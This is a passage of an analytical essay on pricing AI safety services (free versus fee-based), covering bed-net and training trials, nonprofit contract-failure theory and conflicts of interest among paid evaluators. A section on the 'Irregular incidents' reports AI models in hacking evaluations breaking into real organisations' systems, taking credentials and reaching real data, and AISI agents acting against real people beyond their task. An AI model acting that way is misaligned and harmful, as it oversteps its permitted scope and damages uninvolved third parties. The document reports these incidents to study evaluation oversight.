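Places on a taught course are limited too, and selecting people for them can take up a lot of applicants' time. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places on a free fellowship and each spends five hours on the application. Together they spend 5,000 hours, or 100 hours per place, and 950 of them are turned down. A one-hour application would cut this to 20 hours per place, but the selectors would learn less about each applicant. Thinking Machines, an AI company, chose a short form for its grants for outside safety research. In 2026, its *Safety Research Grants* asked for a one-page project summary, CVs and some administrative details, and promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline.

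An online course has little need to select its students, because one more costs it almost nothing. The Center for AI Safety has an introductory course with Coursera, an online learning company. Services that give personal advice have more need to select, because an adviser can take only so many calls. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* is open by application, and the charity says it has helped more than 5,000 people. Successif, listed on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, also gives free advice, to experienced professionals who want to move into work on the risks from advanced AI.

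The main argument for making career advice free is that much of the benefit goes to people other than the client. To find clients who could do a lot for others, advisers can ask applicants about their skills, what they might work on, and whether advice is likely to change their plans. The last question is important because a talented researcher who is about to join a safety team anyway may gain little from the call.

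The argument for free advice applies most clearly to students, who have little money, and to people who don't yet know whether they want to work on AI safety. It is weaker for a well-paid person who has already decided to change careers and mainly wants help with job applications. One adviser at 80,000 Hours also argued that such advice should be free because nobody outside the movement sells it. That doesn't follow, because the only seller of a service can usually charge a good price for it. The case for making it free has to rest on the benefit to other people or the client's lack of money.

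### Why not give clients the money?

A reader commenting on the series objected that if an agency's only advantage is its lower price, donors could get the same result by giving more money to its clients. Suppose the agency charges $50 for an hour that costs $100, and donors cover the rest. The donors could instead give the client $50, and the client could either buy the hour at full price or spend the money on something it needed more. Donors would also avoid having to recruit developers and build an organisation.

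This is a strong objection to a discounted agency. The author replied that the set-up costs are mostly fixed, so they matter less as an agency grows, and that taxes on the client's payments could make the two arrangements unequal. The main reply, though, was that a fully donor-funded agency does things that cash cannot easily do. Nobody can give cash to a project that has no owner. Ten organisations with $10,000 each may still fail to agree on a shared tool. Money that a client receives for one project doesn't move to a better one when the first runs into trouble.

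The volunteer research group is a harder case. The author asked its member whether the website was simply not worth building, since the group would not have paid even a discounted price and doubted that a funder would. The member answered that time and certainty were the real obstacles. The numbers give this some support. The Altruistic Agency's median estimate was that a professional works five times as fast. At that rate, 50 to 100 hours of website maintenance would have taken a professional 10 to 20 hours and cost $1,000 to $2,000 at $100 an hour. Applying for, assessing and reporting on a grant that small might cost nearly as much as the work itself. A free agency makes sense for jobs of this size because it avoids a separate funding decision for each one.

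Established organisations are better off with the money, because they have a budget, someone who can manage a contract, and a sense of what else they could spend it on. But even they may have trouble finding a good supplier. Another reader of the series was happy to pay market rates and was still looking for a technology agency he could trust. A list of vetted commercial agencies could give him the recommendation he needed at much less cost than a new free agency.

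### Applicants who exaggerate

Another objection is that free labour rewards people who overstate the value of their projects. Suppose two laboratories each ask for a month of engineering that costs $20,000. The first would gain $30,000 from the help and says so. The second would gain $10,000 but claims $40,000. If the provider can help only one and believes both applications, it will choose the second, which would gain less.

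A price of $20,000 would deter the second laboratory if it were lying, because it would not spend $20,000 to gain $10,000. The price would not help if the laboratory sincerely believed its own figure. The reader who raised the objection was also worried about sincere overestimates. Among many applicants, those who most overestimate the value of free help will tend to make the most impressive requests, and may crowd out people with better projects.

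The series' author replied that the same people would make the same claims to grantmakers if they had to pay for the work, so free provision creates no new problem. The reader accepted this for new organisations but not for established ones. A funder can compare an established organisation's total results with its total spending. If the organisation keeps buying software it doesn't need, its results will look poor for their cost, and the funder can give less next time. Free software doesn't appear in the organisation's accounts, so the same mistakes are harder to see.

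The reader is right about this, but a free provider can easily reduce the problem by recording what each job cost and sending the figure to both the client and the client's funder. The client then has some reason to be careful about what it asks for, because the funder will take the help into account when judging the client's results. This won't work for a project that never applies for another grant. For larger requests, the provider could let a grantmaker choose the projects, as the author suggested, though this would save grantmakers less time.

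### Judging from a distance

The grant evaluator quoted in the previous section, who thinks grantmakers judge projects from too far away, adds that free services increase grantmakers' workload. Users already have to decide whether a service is worth their time, and if it is free, overworked evaluators must also decide whether it is worth a grant. The evaluator would trust paying customers more than a grant as evidence that a service is good, even if the customers were much less prestigious than the funder.

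The grantmaker can judge the provider and leave the provider's staff to judge the users, which they do after talking to them and sometimes after working with them for weeks. A developer who has looked at a charity's website may know better than the charity what is wrong with it. An organisation with no technical staff has trouble assessing the developers it might hire, so its willingness to pay for one is not very good evidence of how much it needs one.

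The provider's staff know much less about whether the client's work matters. An engineer can see that better code would make a laboratory's experiments run twice as fast, but not know whether those experiments would make AI any safer. Judging that requires someone who understands the research, and such a person often already works for a grantmaker. A free provider that serves only organisations with a recent grant can rely on the grantmaker's judgement at no cost, but it will miss the small projects that no organisation owns, which are the best reason for making the service free.

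## Experiments that compare charging with giving away

People debating whether to charge for AI safety services rely on estimates, analogies and small pilots rather than trials that compare charging with giving away. The Altruistic Agency's pilot, for example, had no paying clients to compare with those it served for free. A proper trial would offer the same service to similar users at randomly assigned prices, then check what each user did with it. Such a trial is hard to run because the field has few users and no agreed way to measure whether a service has made AI safer.

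Economists have run trials comparing charging with giving away for cheap health products in Africa and for training for small businesses. A bed net is very different from a month of engineering, but the arguments about pricing are similar. Supporters of fees expect people who pay to make better use of what they get, and expect a price to screen out those who need the product less. Supporters of free provision expect that charging will mainly reduce the number of people who get the product.

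### Three health products

*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) describes an experiment with insecticide-treated bed nets at 20 clinics for pregnant women in western Kenya. The nets protect the people who sleep under them and help their neighbours by killing mosquitoes. The researchers randomly assigned five clinics to give nets away, five to charge 10 Kenyan shillings ($0.15), three to charge 20 shillings and three to charge 40 ($0.60). The other four received no nets. Even the highest price was only a tenth of the cost of a net. Staff later interviewed 226 of the women at home and checked whether their nets were hanging.

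Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, studied deworming pills in Kenyan primary schools. Fifty schools had given out the pills free for two or three years. In 2001, half of them, chosen at random, began charging each family 30 or 100 shillings, depending on which drugs the children needed. This came to slightly more than $0.30 per child, about a fifth of the cost. A treated child stops spreading worms, and the researchers attribute three quarters of the benefit of treatment to the protection of other people.

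Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, went door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, offering about 1,000 households Clorin, a chlorine solution for disinfecting drinking water. They quoted each household a random price no higher than the shop price of about $0.25. About two weeks later they returned, asked about Clorin and tested the household's stored water for chlorine.

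### How many people took the product

| Product | User's share of the cost | Share of people who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Bed net | Nothing | 99% |
| Bed net | 2.5% (10 shillings) | 92% |
| Bed net | 5% (20 shillings) | 82% |
| Bed net | 10% (40 shillings) | 41% |
| Worm pills | Nothing | 75% |
| Worm pills | About 20% | 19% |

Small fees greatly reduced take-up of both the nets and the pills. Charging 10 shillings for a net put few women off, and most of the fall came between 20 and 40 shillings. For the pills, the obstacle seems to have been having to pay at all. The fee was per family, so families with several children at a school paid less per child, but this made no difference to whether they paid. Demand for Clorin fell more gently. A 1% increase in price reduced purchases by 0.67%, according to *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that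 specialises in such trials.

The worm-pill fee also saved the programme little money. Kremer and Miguel put the programme's cost at $1.48 per pupil when the pills were free and $1.37 when families paid, so by charging, the programme could treat about 8% more pupils on a fixed budget. Families paid about $0.30 per child, but each school visit cost $15 however many pupils took the pills, and the fee meant that cost was spread over fewer pupils.

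Cohen and Dupas estimated how many children's lives the nets would save, using nine sets of assumptions about how well nets protect users and their neighbours. Under all nine, free nets would save more than twice as many lives as nets sold for 40 shillings. The cost per life saved differed much less, with free nets cheaper in five cases and 40-shilling nets cheaper in four. The trial therefore strongly supports free nets if the aim is to save as many children as possible, but less strongly if the budget is fixed. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* credits this trial and similar ones with helping to persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health products.

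### Whether people who paid used it more

Buyers might use a product more at a higher price for two reasons. The price may deter people who wouldn't have used it anyway, which economists call a screening effect. Or paying may make people use the product more because they don't want to feel they have wasted their money, which is a sunk-cost effect. If the sunk-cost effect were the only one, a provider could make its users more committed by charging everyone a token fee.

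The experiments in Kenya and Zambia used surprise discounts to separate the two. At some clinics, a woman who had already put her money on the counter drew an envelope that might give her the net at a lower price or for free. All the women who drew envelopes at a clinic had been willing to pay the same posted price, so if those who paid more later used their nets more, the payment itself must have been the cause.

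Neither team found a reliable sunk-cost effect. The Kenyan estimate is imprecise and is compatible with an extra 10 shillings reducing use by 16 percentage points or increasing it by 10. The Zambian estimates are precise enough to rule out a sunk-cost effect about as large as the screening effect there. Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether paying something led to more use than paying nothing. Use was higher among people who paid, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is poor support for Bertini and colleagues' advice, described earlier, that nonprofits should charge a nominal fee to make people more engaged.

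The two teams disagree about screening. In Zambia, a 10% higher price meant about 4% more use among the households that bought Clorin. It also meant 6.7% fewer buyers, so the total number of households using it in their water fell by about 3%. A household's willingness to pay predicted use better than the best combination of household characteristics from the researchers' survey. This gives some support to selecting recipients by price rather than by application, although a good application tells a provider more than a survey of household characteristics does.

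In Kenya, 62% of the women visited said they were using their nets, and this share did not rise steadily with the price. Women who had paid 40 shillings were about 10 percentage points more likely to use their net than women who got one free, while those who had paid 10 shillings were about 13 points less likely. Either difference could be due to chance. Because many more women took the free nets, 65% of all the women at the free clinics were using one, compared with 15% at the 40-shilling clinics.

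Cohen and Dupas give a formula that shows why this matters for subsidies. Let *k* be the benefit to outsiders from each net in use, and *s* the share of the extra nets taken because of a larger subsidy that people actually use. The best subsidy per net is then

*T* = *k* × *s*.

The subsidy should equal the external benefit multiplied by *s*, the share of extra nets that people use. Charging 40 shillings reduced take-up by 58 percentage points and use by 55, so *s* was about 0.95, and nearly all the women who didn't get a net because of the price would have used one. The margin of error is wide, from 0.58 to 1.31. The Zambian figures imply that *s* was below one half for Clorin.

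The products may explain the difference. Clorin is bleach, and households that didn't put it in their water probably cleaned with it. A low price therefore attracted people who wanted a cheap cleaner. Few of the Kenyan women had a better use for a net than sleeping under it, and more than 90% of them kept theirs.

### Whether the price selected those who needed it most

Malaria causes anaemia, so Cohen and Dupas used blood tests to judge which women most needed a net. Women who paid were no more anaemic than the average patient at the clinics without nets. Women who got free nets were less anaemic than average, probably because the offer brought some of them back for a check-up while the iron tablets from their last visit were still working. Still, free distribution reached far more women with anaemia, because almost everyone offered a free net took one.

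The 40-shilling price may have selected for wealth instead. Buyers at that price were more likely to be able to read, wear shoes and own livestock than women at the clinics without nets, but the comparison included only 28 buyers, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers saw no mismanagement at the five clinics that gave nets away, but four of the eleven that charged sold some nets to people outside the programme.

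The worm-pill fee did no better at directing treatment to those in need, since infected pupils were no more likely than others to pay. J-PAL reports no sign that higher prices put off poorer or less educated households in Zambia, but this isn't surprising because Clorin costs so little. The trial measured who used Clorin, not who would otherwise have fallen ill, so it doesn't show whether charging directed Clorin to the households most at risk.

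### Training and consulting for small firms

Small firms buying professional help are a closer match for AI safety organisations. Maffioli, McKenzie and Ubfal (2023), in *Estimating the Demand for Business Training*, ran two experiments with entrepreneurs in Jamaica. In one, each entrepreneur was offered a course at a fixed price. In the other, entrepreneurs named the most they would pay before learning a randomly drawn price, and bought the course at that price if it was no higher than their own figure. This gave them a reason to name their true maximum, since a lower figure could make them miss a course they wanted and a higher one could make them overpay.

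Most entrepreneurs were willing to pay something. But an earlier version of *Estimating the Demand for Business Training* reports that 76% attended when the course was free, 43% when they had to pay a quarter of its cost, and only 11% at full cost. Letting people pay in instalments didn't help, which suggests that a temporary lack of cash was not the main obstacle. The higher prices screened out poorer and less educated entrepreneurs.

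For a donor with a limited budget, charging a quarter of the cost looks better here than it did for worm pills. If each place costs the same to provide, the money for 30 free places would cover 40 at that price. Whether the 40 would gain more in total than the 30 is unknown. The researchers surveyed the entrepreneurs afterwards, but their willingness to answer depended heavily on the price they had paid, so the researchers used the answers only in an appendix, as they explain in *Replication Package for Estimating the Demand for Business Training* (2022).

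An entrepreneur may also turn down a course because they can't judge it in advance. In a 2019 article, *The impact of price on the provision of business training in Jamaica*, the same researchers list this among the usual reasons for subsidies, along with lack of credit and reluctance to risk money on an uncertain return. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, provide some evidence that firms don't buy help that would benefit them. They offered a year of subsidised management consulting to some of 432 Mexican firms, chosen at random, and made no offer to the rest. The firms with access became more productive, and five years later they employed about 50% more people than the comparison firms. The trial didn't include free consulting, so it can't show whether that would have worked better or worse. But it does suggest that when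 a firm refuses to pay full price for a service, this is only weak evidence that the service wouldn't help it much.

A voucher lets a firm choose its supplier. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi and colleagues, 2013) assessed a British scheme of the same name, which used a lottery to give 150 small firms in the Manchester area £4,000 vouchers to spend with creative businesses such as designers. Each firm had to add at least £1,000 of its own. Six months after their projects, the winners were more innovative and had grown faster than the firms that missed out, but the researchers could no longer detect these benefits after a year. Again, the trial did not compare part-paid vouchers with free ones.

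People who run such programmes often believe that free clients don't try hard enough. Argidius-ANDE's *Business Development Service Providers Should Charge* describes a chief executive who gave little attention to the help on offer because it was free, and later admitted that he or she would have tried harder after paying. Two other providers in the same programme charged what they considered market rates and did well. These are anecdotes, and the providers that charged may have been better run. But the health trials don't refute them, because a busy executive may notice a bill of several thousand dollars more than a household notices a few cents.

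### What this means for AI safety services

The fall in take-up matters most for services such as online courses, where another user costs almost nothing. The Kenyan results are a good reason not to charge even a small fee for such a course, particularly if it is meant for students. But an engineering team with a six-month waiting list will still be fully booked if a fee halves the number of requests. For that team, the important question is whether the remaining clients are better ones, and the trials conflict on this.

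A mistake about who gets the service also costs more. An unused net wastes a few dollars, while a month of engineering on a tool that nobody uses might waste $20,000. Spending several hours interviewing a client can be worthwhile before committing that much, but interviewing every pregnant woman about her plans for a net would not be. Providers of expensive services can therefore use interviews instead of prices to decide who gets the service, an option the clinics didn't have. They can also see whether the client is using the work, much as school staff could see children swallow the pills.

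The price of Clorin deterred households that wanted it mainly for cleaning, because cleaning wasn't worth much to them. Charging for computing power would not screen out unwanted uses in this way, because companies training more capable models can usually outbid safety researchers.

Grant-funded researchers may respond to prices quite differently from Kenyan mothers or Jamaican shopkeepers. An established laboratory can pay $20,000 from its budget without depriving anyone of necessities, and it may be used to buying professional services. But a doctoral student without a grant is more like the poorer Jamaican entrepreneurs, and a fee would probably exclude many good students along with the uncommitted ones.

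Worm pills are the best comparison for services that mostly benefit people other than the user. Kremer and Miguel found that for each additional parent a family knew with a child at a school that had received the pills early, the family became about 3 percentage points less likely to take them, and more likely to say that they didn't work. Families may have learned from these parents how little of the benefit went to their own children. A business that tries free monitoring software could likewise learn that it mainly protects other people, and cancel when the subsidy ends, though a safety organisation that wants to protect other people has less reason to cancel.

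A provider could test some of this by quoting its own clients random prices and then refunding part of the fee to a random half of those who accept, as the Kenyan clinics did. In a small community, though, clients would soon hear about the refunds. A single provider may also have too few clients to detect small effects. If the Altruistic Agency had charged half of its 45 or so clients, and about half of all clients would normally keep using its work, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in use between the two groups. That is enough to reveal a collapse in demand like the one in Kenya, but several providers would have to pool their results to find out whether paying clients make somewhat better use of an engineer's time.

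## What keeps providers and users from wasting money

In the health trials, a free bed net was the same product as one sold for 40 shillings. An engineer's work varies more in quality, and it may get worse if the people who notice its faults can't do anything about them. How users pay can therefore affect a service's quality as well as who receives it.

### How poor work comes to light

Suppose an engineering team costs $50,000 a month and spends two months building a tool that is too slow to use (the figures are invented). If the laboratory that wanted the tool is paying, it can decline to extend the contract after losing $100,000. If a donor gave the team a one-year grant instead, the laboratory can complain or stop using the tool, but the team's income stays the same. The donor may not hear about the problem until the grant comes up for renewal ten months later, after the team has spent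 another $500,000, perhaps on equally bad work.

Manifund estimates that donors' decisions come 3 to 12 months apart, while revenue can respond to users within days or even seconds. The faster figures apply to software that customers pay for as they use it. A consultancy on an annual contract may wait as long to learn whether its client will renew as a grantee waits for a donor's decision. Manifund also points out that a customer knows whether a product helped, whereas a grantmaker often has to work out what people in the future would want. If a donor covers part of the cost, the provider still loses some income when a client leaves, and it loses more if the donor pays a set amount per client than if the donor pays a lump sum.

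Slow feedback makes it easy for a nonprofit to drift into work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing. One person with long experience of nonprofit boards and funders thinks most new nonprofits do this, but isn't sure slow feedback is the main reason. An organisation that discovers its work is useless also has little reason to admit it, because it would win praise but lose its funding. Donors could offer to keep paying staff for a while if an organisation closes voluntarily. Six months of salaries would cost less than three more years of pointless work, although a generous offer might attract people who never expected their project to succeed.

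### Pleasing donors and pleasing customers

Fast feedback is useful only if it rewards the right thing. For this reason, one career adviser in AI safety tells founders to try the nonprofit route first. Donors pull a provider towards their own view of what reduces risk, but most of them want to reduce it. Customers want help with the problems they have now. A company that listens to them will get better at making things that sell, whether or not those things make AI safer.

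Defenders of fees reply that a test for dangerous capabilities achieves nothing if no developer adopts it, so part of a provider's work is learning what developers will use. But developers might adopt a test that is unrelated to severe risks, and the provider could mistake its sales for progress. Manifund, which favours fees, accepts that revenue is only a proxy for doing good, because companies can make money from addictive products or by harming people other than their customers.

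Customer feedback is more informative for some services than for others. A business that buys software to stop AI agents from deleting its files will soon notice if the software doesn't work, and its interests are much the same as everyone else's. Customer satisfaction is weak evidence that a test works when the test looks for a rare capability that would mostly harm the public. Donors may not be able to judge such a test either, but they have more reason to ask whether it detects the capability.

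### Contract failure

Sometimes the buyer can't tell good work from bad. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called the resulting problem *contract failure* and used it to explain why nonprofits exist. His *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981) illustrates it with services that one person buys for another, public goods, and complex personal services. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* mentions famine relief abroad, which the donor never sees, and nursing care, which is hard for anyone to monitor.

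In these cases, a company's owner can skimp on the work and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers have less to gain from skimping because they can't legally take the profits. Buyers and donors may therefore trust a nonprofit more, even if its managers are no more honest than anyone else. This argument depends on legal form, so it applies equally to a nonprofit that charges fees and one that relies on donations.

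### Why a selfish founder might choose a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turn this idea into a simple model. A founder chooses a legal form, sells a service, and only then decides how well to do the work. No court can verify its quality, but buyers correctly predict what each kind of founder will do. They pay

*P* = *z* − *m*(*Q* − *q*),

where *Q* is the ideal quality, *q* is the quality they expect, *z* is what the service would be worth to them at the ideal quality, and *m* is how much they mind each unit that is missing.

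Quality *q* costs *c*(*q*) to produce, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The founder also loses *r* for each missing unit, either because it damages her reputation or because she cares about her customers.

The provider chooses the quality of her work after the buyer has paid. If she owns a company, she keeps every dollar she saves, so she improves the work only until another unit of quality would cost her *r*. If she runs a nonprofit, she can spend the surplus only on perks, such as better offices and shorter hours. A dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars to her, where *d* is less than 1, so she has less reason to save money and improves the work until another unit would cost *r*/*d*. The nonprofit's quality, *N*, is therefore higher than the company's, *F*, and buyers will pay more for it.

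She chooses the nonprofit if

(*r* + *m*)(*N* − *F*) − [*c*(*N*) − *c*(*F*)] > (1 − *d*)[*z* − *m*(*Q* − *N*) − *c*(*N*)].

The left side is what she gains by committing herself to better work: a higher price and a smaller loss from falling short, minus the extra cost. The right side is what she loses by taking her surplus as perks instead of cash.

In this invented example, quality is on a scale up to *Q* = 25 and money is in thousands of dollars. The other values are *z* = 560, *m* = 20, *r* = 10 and *d* = 0.5, and quality *q* costs *q*²/2.

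| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 20 |
| Price | $260,000 | $460,000 |
| Cost of the work | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Surplus | $210,000 | $260,000 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | $210,000 | $130,000 |
| Her loss from falling short of the ideal | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Her net gain | $60,000 | $80,000 |

The left side of the condition is $150,000 and the right side is $130,000, so even a founder who cares only about herself would choose the nonprofit. If the service were worth $140,000 more to buyers, she would choose the company, because the surplus would be more than she could enjoy as perks. She would also choose the company if buyers cared little about hidden quality.

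The two forms waste money in different ways. The company skimps on work that buyers would have paid for. The nonprofit does better work but spends $260,000 on perks that the founder values at half that. A board of donors can limit spending on perks because donors get no benefit from them.

Glaeser and Shleifer also show how donations can improve quality. If each additional perk is worth less to a nonprofit's founder than the last, a large gift reduces her incentive to save money by lowering quality. A gift to a company doesn't change its owner's incentives, because another dollar of income is worth about as much to her as before. Donors therefore have a reason to prefer nonprofits even without tax relief.

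#### How far to trust the model

The evidence for the model is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier work that found for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm. But some studies of hospitals had trouble finding a difference in quality. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that when quality is too hard to write into a contract, it may also be too hard for researchers to measure. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to disprove.

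Reputation can also make nonprofit status unnecessary. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) notes that, in theory, strong enough market penalties should secure good quality whatever the provider's legal form. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends the model to repeated dealings and finds that founders prefer the for-profit form when they can sustain a reputation. Glaeser and Shleifer use reputation and competition to explain why there are nonprofit hospitals but no nonprofit doctors, since patients can easily switch doctors or get a second opinion.

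Other critics think the theory covers too much. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain organisations that serve donors, but confuses the analysis of ones that serve customers. Even supporters think the problem is much weaker when a nonprofit sells its services. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong method.

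The quality a founder delivers depends on what she stands to lose as well as what she gains. In the example above, both founders lose the same amount, *r*, when they fall short. But the head of a nonprofit owns no shares that would fall in value after a scandal, so she may have less to lose. If her *r* were 5 instead of 10, she would deliver a quality of 10, the same as the company.

### A safety test that may have missed something

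A developer that buys a test for dangerous capabilities can't easily tell how thorough it was. If the evaluator reports finding nothing, the model may be safe or the evaluator may not have looked hard enough.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten has a dangerous capability, which a thorough test finds 90% of the time and a cheap test finds half the time. Neither test raises false alarms. The thorough evaluator will give 91% of models a clean report, and the cheap one will give 95% a clean report. A developer would need several hundred reports from each to tell them apart reliably, and no developer releases that many models. It might learn of a miss only when another tester finds the capability or somebody uses it to cause harm. A good reputation therefore takes a long time to earn and isn't very informative, which strengthens the case for a nonprofit evaluator. It would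 also help if the evaluator did not depend on the developer for its income.

Buyers can check some of this hidden quality themselves. For example, a developer could train a model to have a known dangerous capability, include it among the models it sends for evaluation, and see whether the evaluator finds it. This would expose a careless nonprofit as well as a greedy company, but weakening the profit motive does little to prevent honest mistakes.

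### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a company backed by $80 million from investors, tests how well AI models can hack. In some of its tests in 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The exercises required Anthropic's models to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

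Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate test. It told Irregular on 27 July. It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had broken into outside systems. In the most serious incident, a model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

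OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers these and Anthropic's break-ins to be one issue and told the affected developers in late July. Google was the last to disclose, in September.

#### Who was responsible

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website's, which it attributes to "human oversight". Some models then attacked the real site. The naming error doesn't explain Anthropic's other two incidents, which happened in different scenarios, but in all three the models could reach the internet when they should not have been able to. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that the company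 had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), also blames a misconfigured testing environment. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says either company could have caught it by checking the connection beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more carefully. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked in August whether any affected organisations were considering legal action, but neither Irregular nor its customers answered.

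#### Why paying customers didn't catch it

Irregular's paying customers included some of the most technically skilled companies in the world, but they weren't checking the part of the service where the fault lay. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked especially tests run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

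Sampling is a poor way to find a problem this rare. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Reading a random tenth, over 14,000 runs, would have raised that chance to 47%. It would have been much cheaper and more reliable to check before the tests whether the machines could reach the internet.

Irregular says it usually has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. A customer immediately notices a late report but not a skipped check, so fast feedback can encourage evaluators to put speed ahead of care. There is no evidence that a deadline caused this mistake, though, and Irregular doesn't say that one did.

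OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers of Irregular, said they were still working with the company, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, which describes it as one of only a few organisations able to do such tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and set new conditions before resuming them. Evaluators must now verify before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what it may and may not attack, and monitor the test as it runs. Because there are so few alternatives, setting these conditions was probably a more realistic way to apply pressure than switching providers.

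Outsiders have less information. The Record quotes a critic who complained that Irregular's account lacked dates, the name of anyone responsible for the corrections, and criteria by which others could check them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers should be able to find out whether their tests ran on a setup that turned out to be faulty. For this, the evaluator would have to record the setup used for every test.

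None of this shows that commercial evaluators are less safe than those funded in other ways. The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access for a test, and that some of them acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests and was ready to resume most of its work by October. A fair comparison between funding models would need incident rates per test from many evaluators running tests of similar difficulty, and nobody has published those figures.

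### Waste by users

Clients can waste money by using too much of a service, even an excellent one. Suppose the first hour of an engineer's time is worth about $200 to a laboratory, and each further hour is worth $5 less, until the fortieth is worth almost nothing. Each hour costs $100 to provide. If the help is free, the laboratory uses all 40 hours, which are worth about $4,000 to it and cost $4,000 to provide, so there is almost no net benefit. If the laboratory has to pay $100 an hour, it stops after 20 hours, which are worth about $3,000 and cost $2,000, leaving a net benefit of about $1,000.

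A provider could get the same result by giving each client 20 free hours, if it knew where to set the limit. A limit also wouldn't exclude clients who have no money. But 20 hours would be too few for some projects and too many for others, so the provider would have to make exceptions, and clients would have a reason to exaggerate again.

Funders can misjudge the cost of free help, which is missing from the recipients' accounts, and they can misjudge its benefits too. *Comparing agency organisational models* suggests that several organisations may sometimes claim full credit for the same donation, although its author had not looked into this closely. For instance, one charity may have persuaded someone to give and another advised them where to give. An engineering team and a laboratory could likewise both claim credit for the same tool. A donor who funds both should ask them for one joint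 account of what the tool cost and what it achieved.

### Reviews, bonuses and token prices

*Comparing agency organisational models* describes weak feedback as the deepest problem for a donor-funded agency, and proposes that clients review its work. A client could give one to five stars for several aspects of a job, and these ratings would give the agency more information than a customer's decision whether to hire it again. Clients could also change their reviews later, after seeing whether the code still works. Part of the developers' pay could depend on these reviews.

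The proposal also lists most of its own weaknesses. Clients who pay nothing rarely complain. The agency could tell them what the job cost and ask them to imagine having paid that much, but it's hard to be as strict about imaginary money as about one's own. Clients may also be polite because they have little at stake. Some can't judge code, and the small organisations that most need free help are the least likely to have anyone who can.

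Bonuses could make matters worse. If developers help choose projects, they will favour clients who give generous reviews, and clients will learn to be generous. The agency could adjust for this by comparing each review with the client's average. Four stars from a client who usually gives three and a half would then count for more than four and a half from one who nearly always gives five. But this works only once a client has reviewed several jobs by different developers, and many small clients will never review that many.

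Bonuses also bring back some of the incentive that nonprofit status is meant to weaken. A developer who earns more for satisfied clients has a reason to deliver quickly and neglect whatever the client can't see, such as documentation or tests. The danger is greater with safety evaluators, because clients often can't see their most important work. Reviews are still worth collecting, since they are cheap and would reveal missed deadlines and tools that don't run. But an agency shouldn't base much of its staff's pay on them unless an independent expert also inspects some of the work.

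Nominal fees do the least to prevent waste. The $1 contract suggested for a free agency is too small to deter wasteful requests, and the trials in Kenya and Zambia produced no reliable evidence that paying for something makes people use it more. Asking the client to assign one of its own staff to the project for a few hours a week would be a better test of commitment. The client would give up staff time, which it values, rather than cash, and the engineers would have someone to ask about the work. This requirement would exclude projects that have no staff, so a free agency would need to make an exception for them.

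## Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Irregular's customers chose it, paid it and, in Anthropic's case, set new conditions after the break-ins. Businesses treat most suppliers this way, and it causes little trouble when only the customer relies on the work. But governments, journalists and the public also rely on evaluators' reports when they decide how far to trust a frontier developer. They have no say in who writes those reports. The developer chooses the evaluator and may prefer to keep some findings private.

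### How the conflict arises

When the developer chooses the evaluator, lenient evaluators can get more of the work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would raise serious concerns about 30%, 50% and 70% of borderline models (invented figures). The developer rehires an evaluator after a clean report, and otherwise switches to one of the other two at random. In the long run, the most lenient evaluator will do about half of the assessments and the strictest about a fifth. This can happen even if the developer sincerely believes that the stricter evaluators were just hard to work with.

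The developer also decides what the evaluator can see. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The reviewers of an early Anthropic risk report had to assume that many of the company's answers were honest, and they warned that their methods would not stop a developer from gaming the review.

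Finally, the developer pays the evaluator and can decline to hire it again. Let *V* be the value to the evaluator of the developer's future business, and *d* the extra chance of losing it after a critical report. If the evaluator softens the report instead, there is a chance *q* that somebody exposes this, which would cost it *R* in lost work elsewhere. Softening the report pays if

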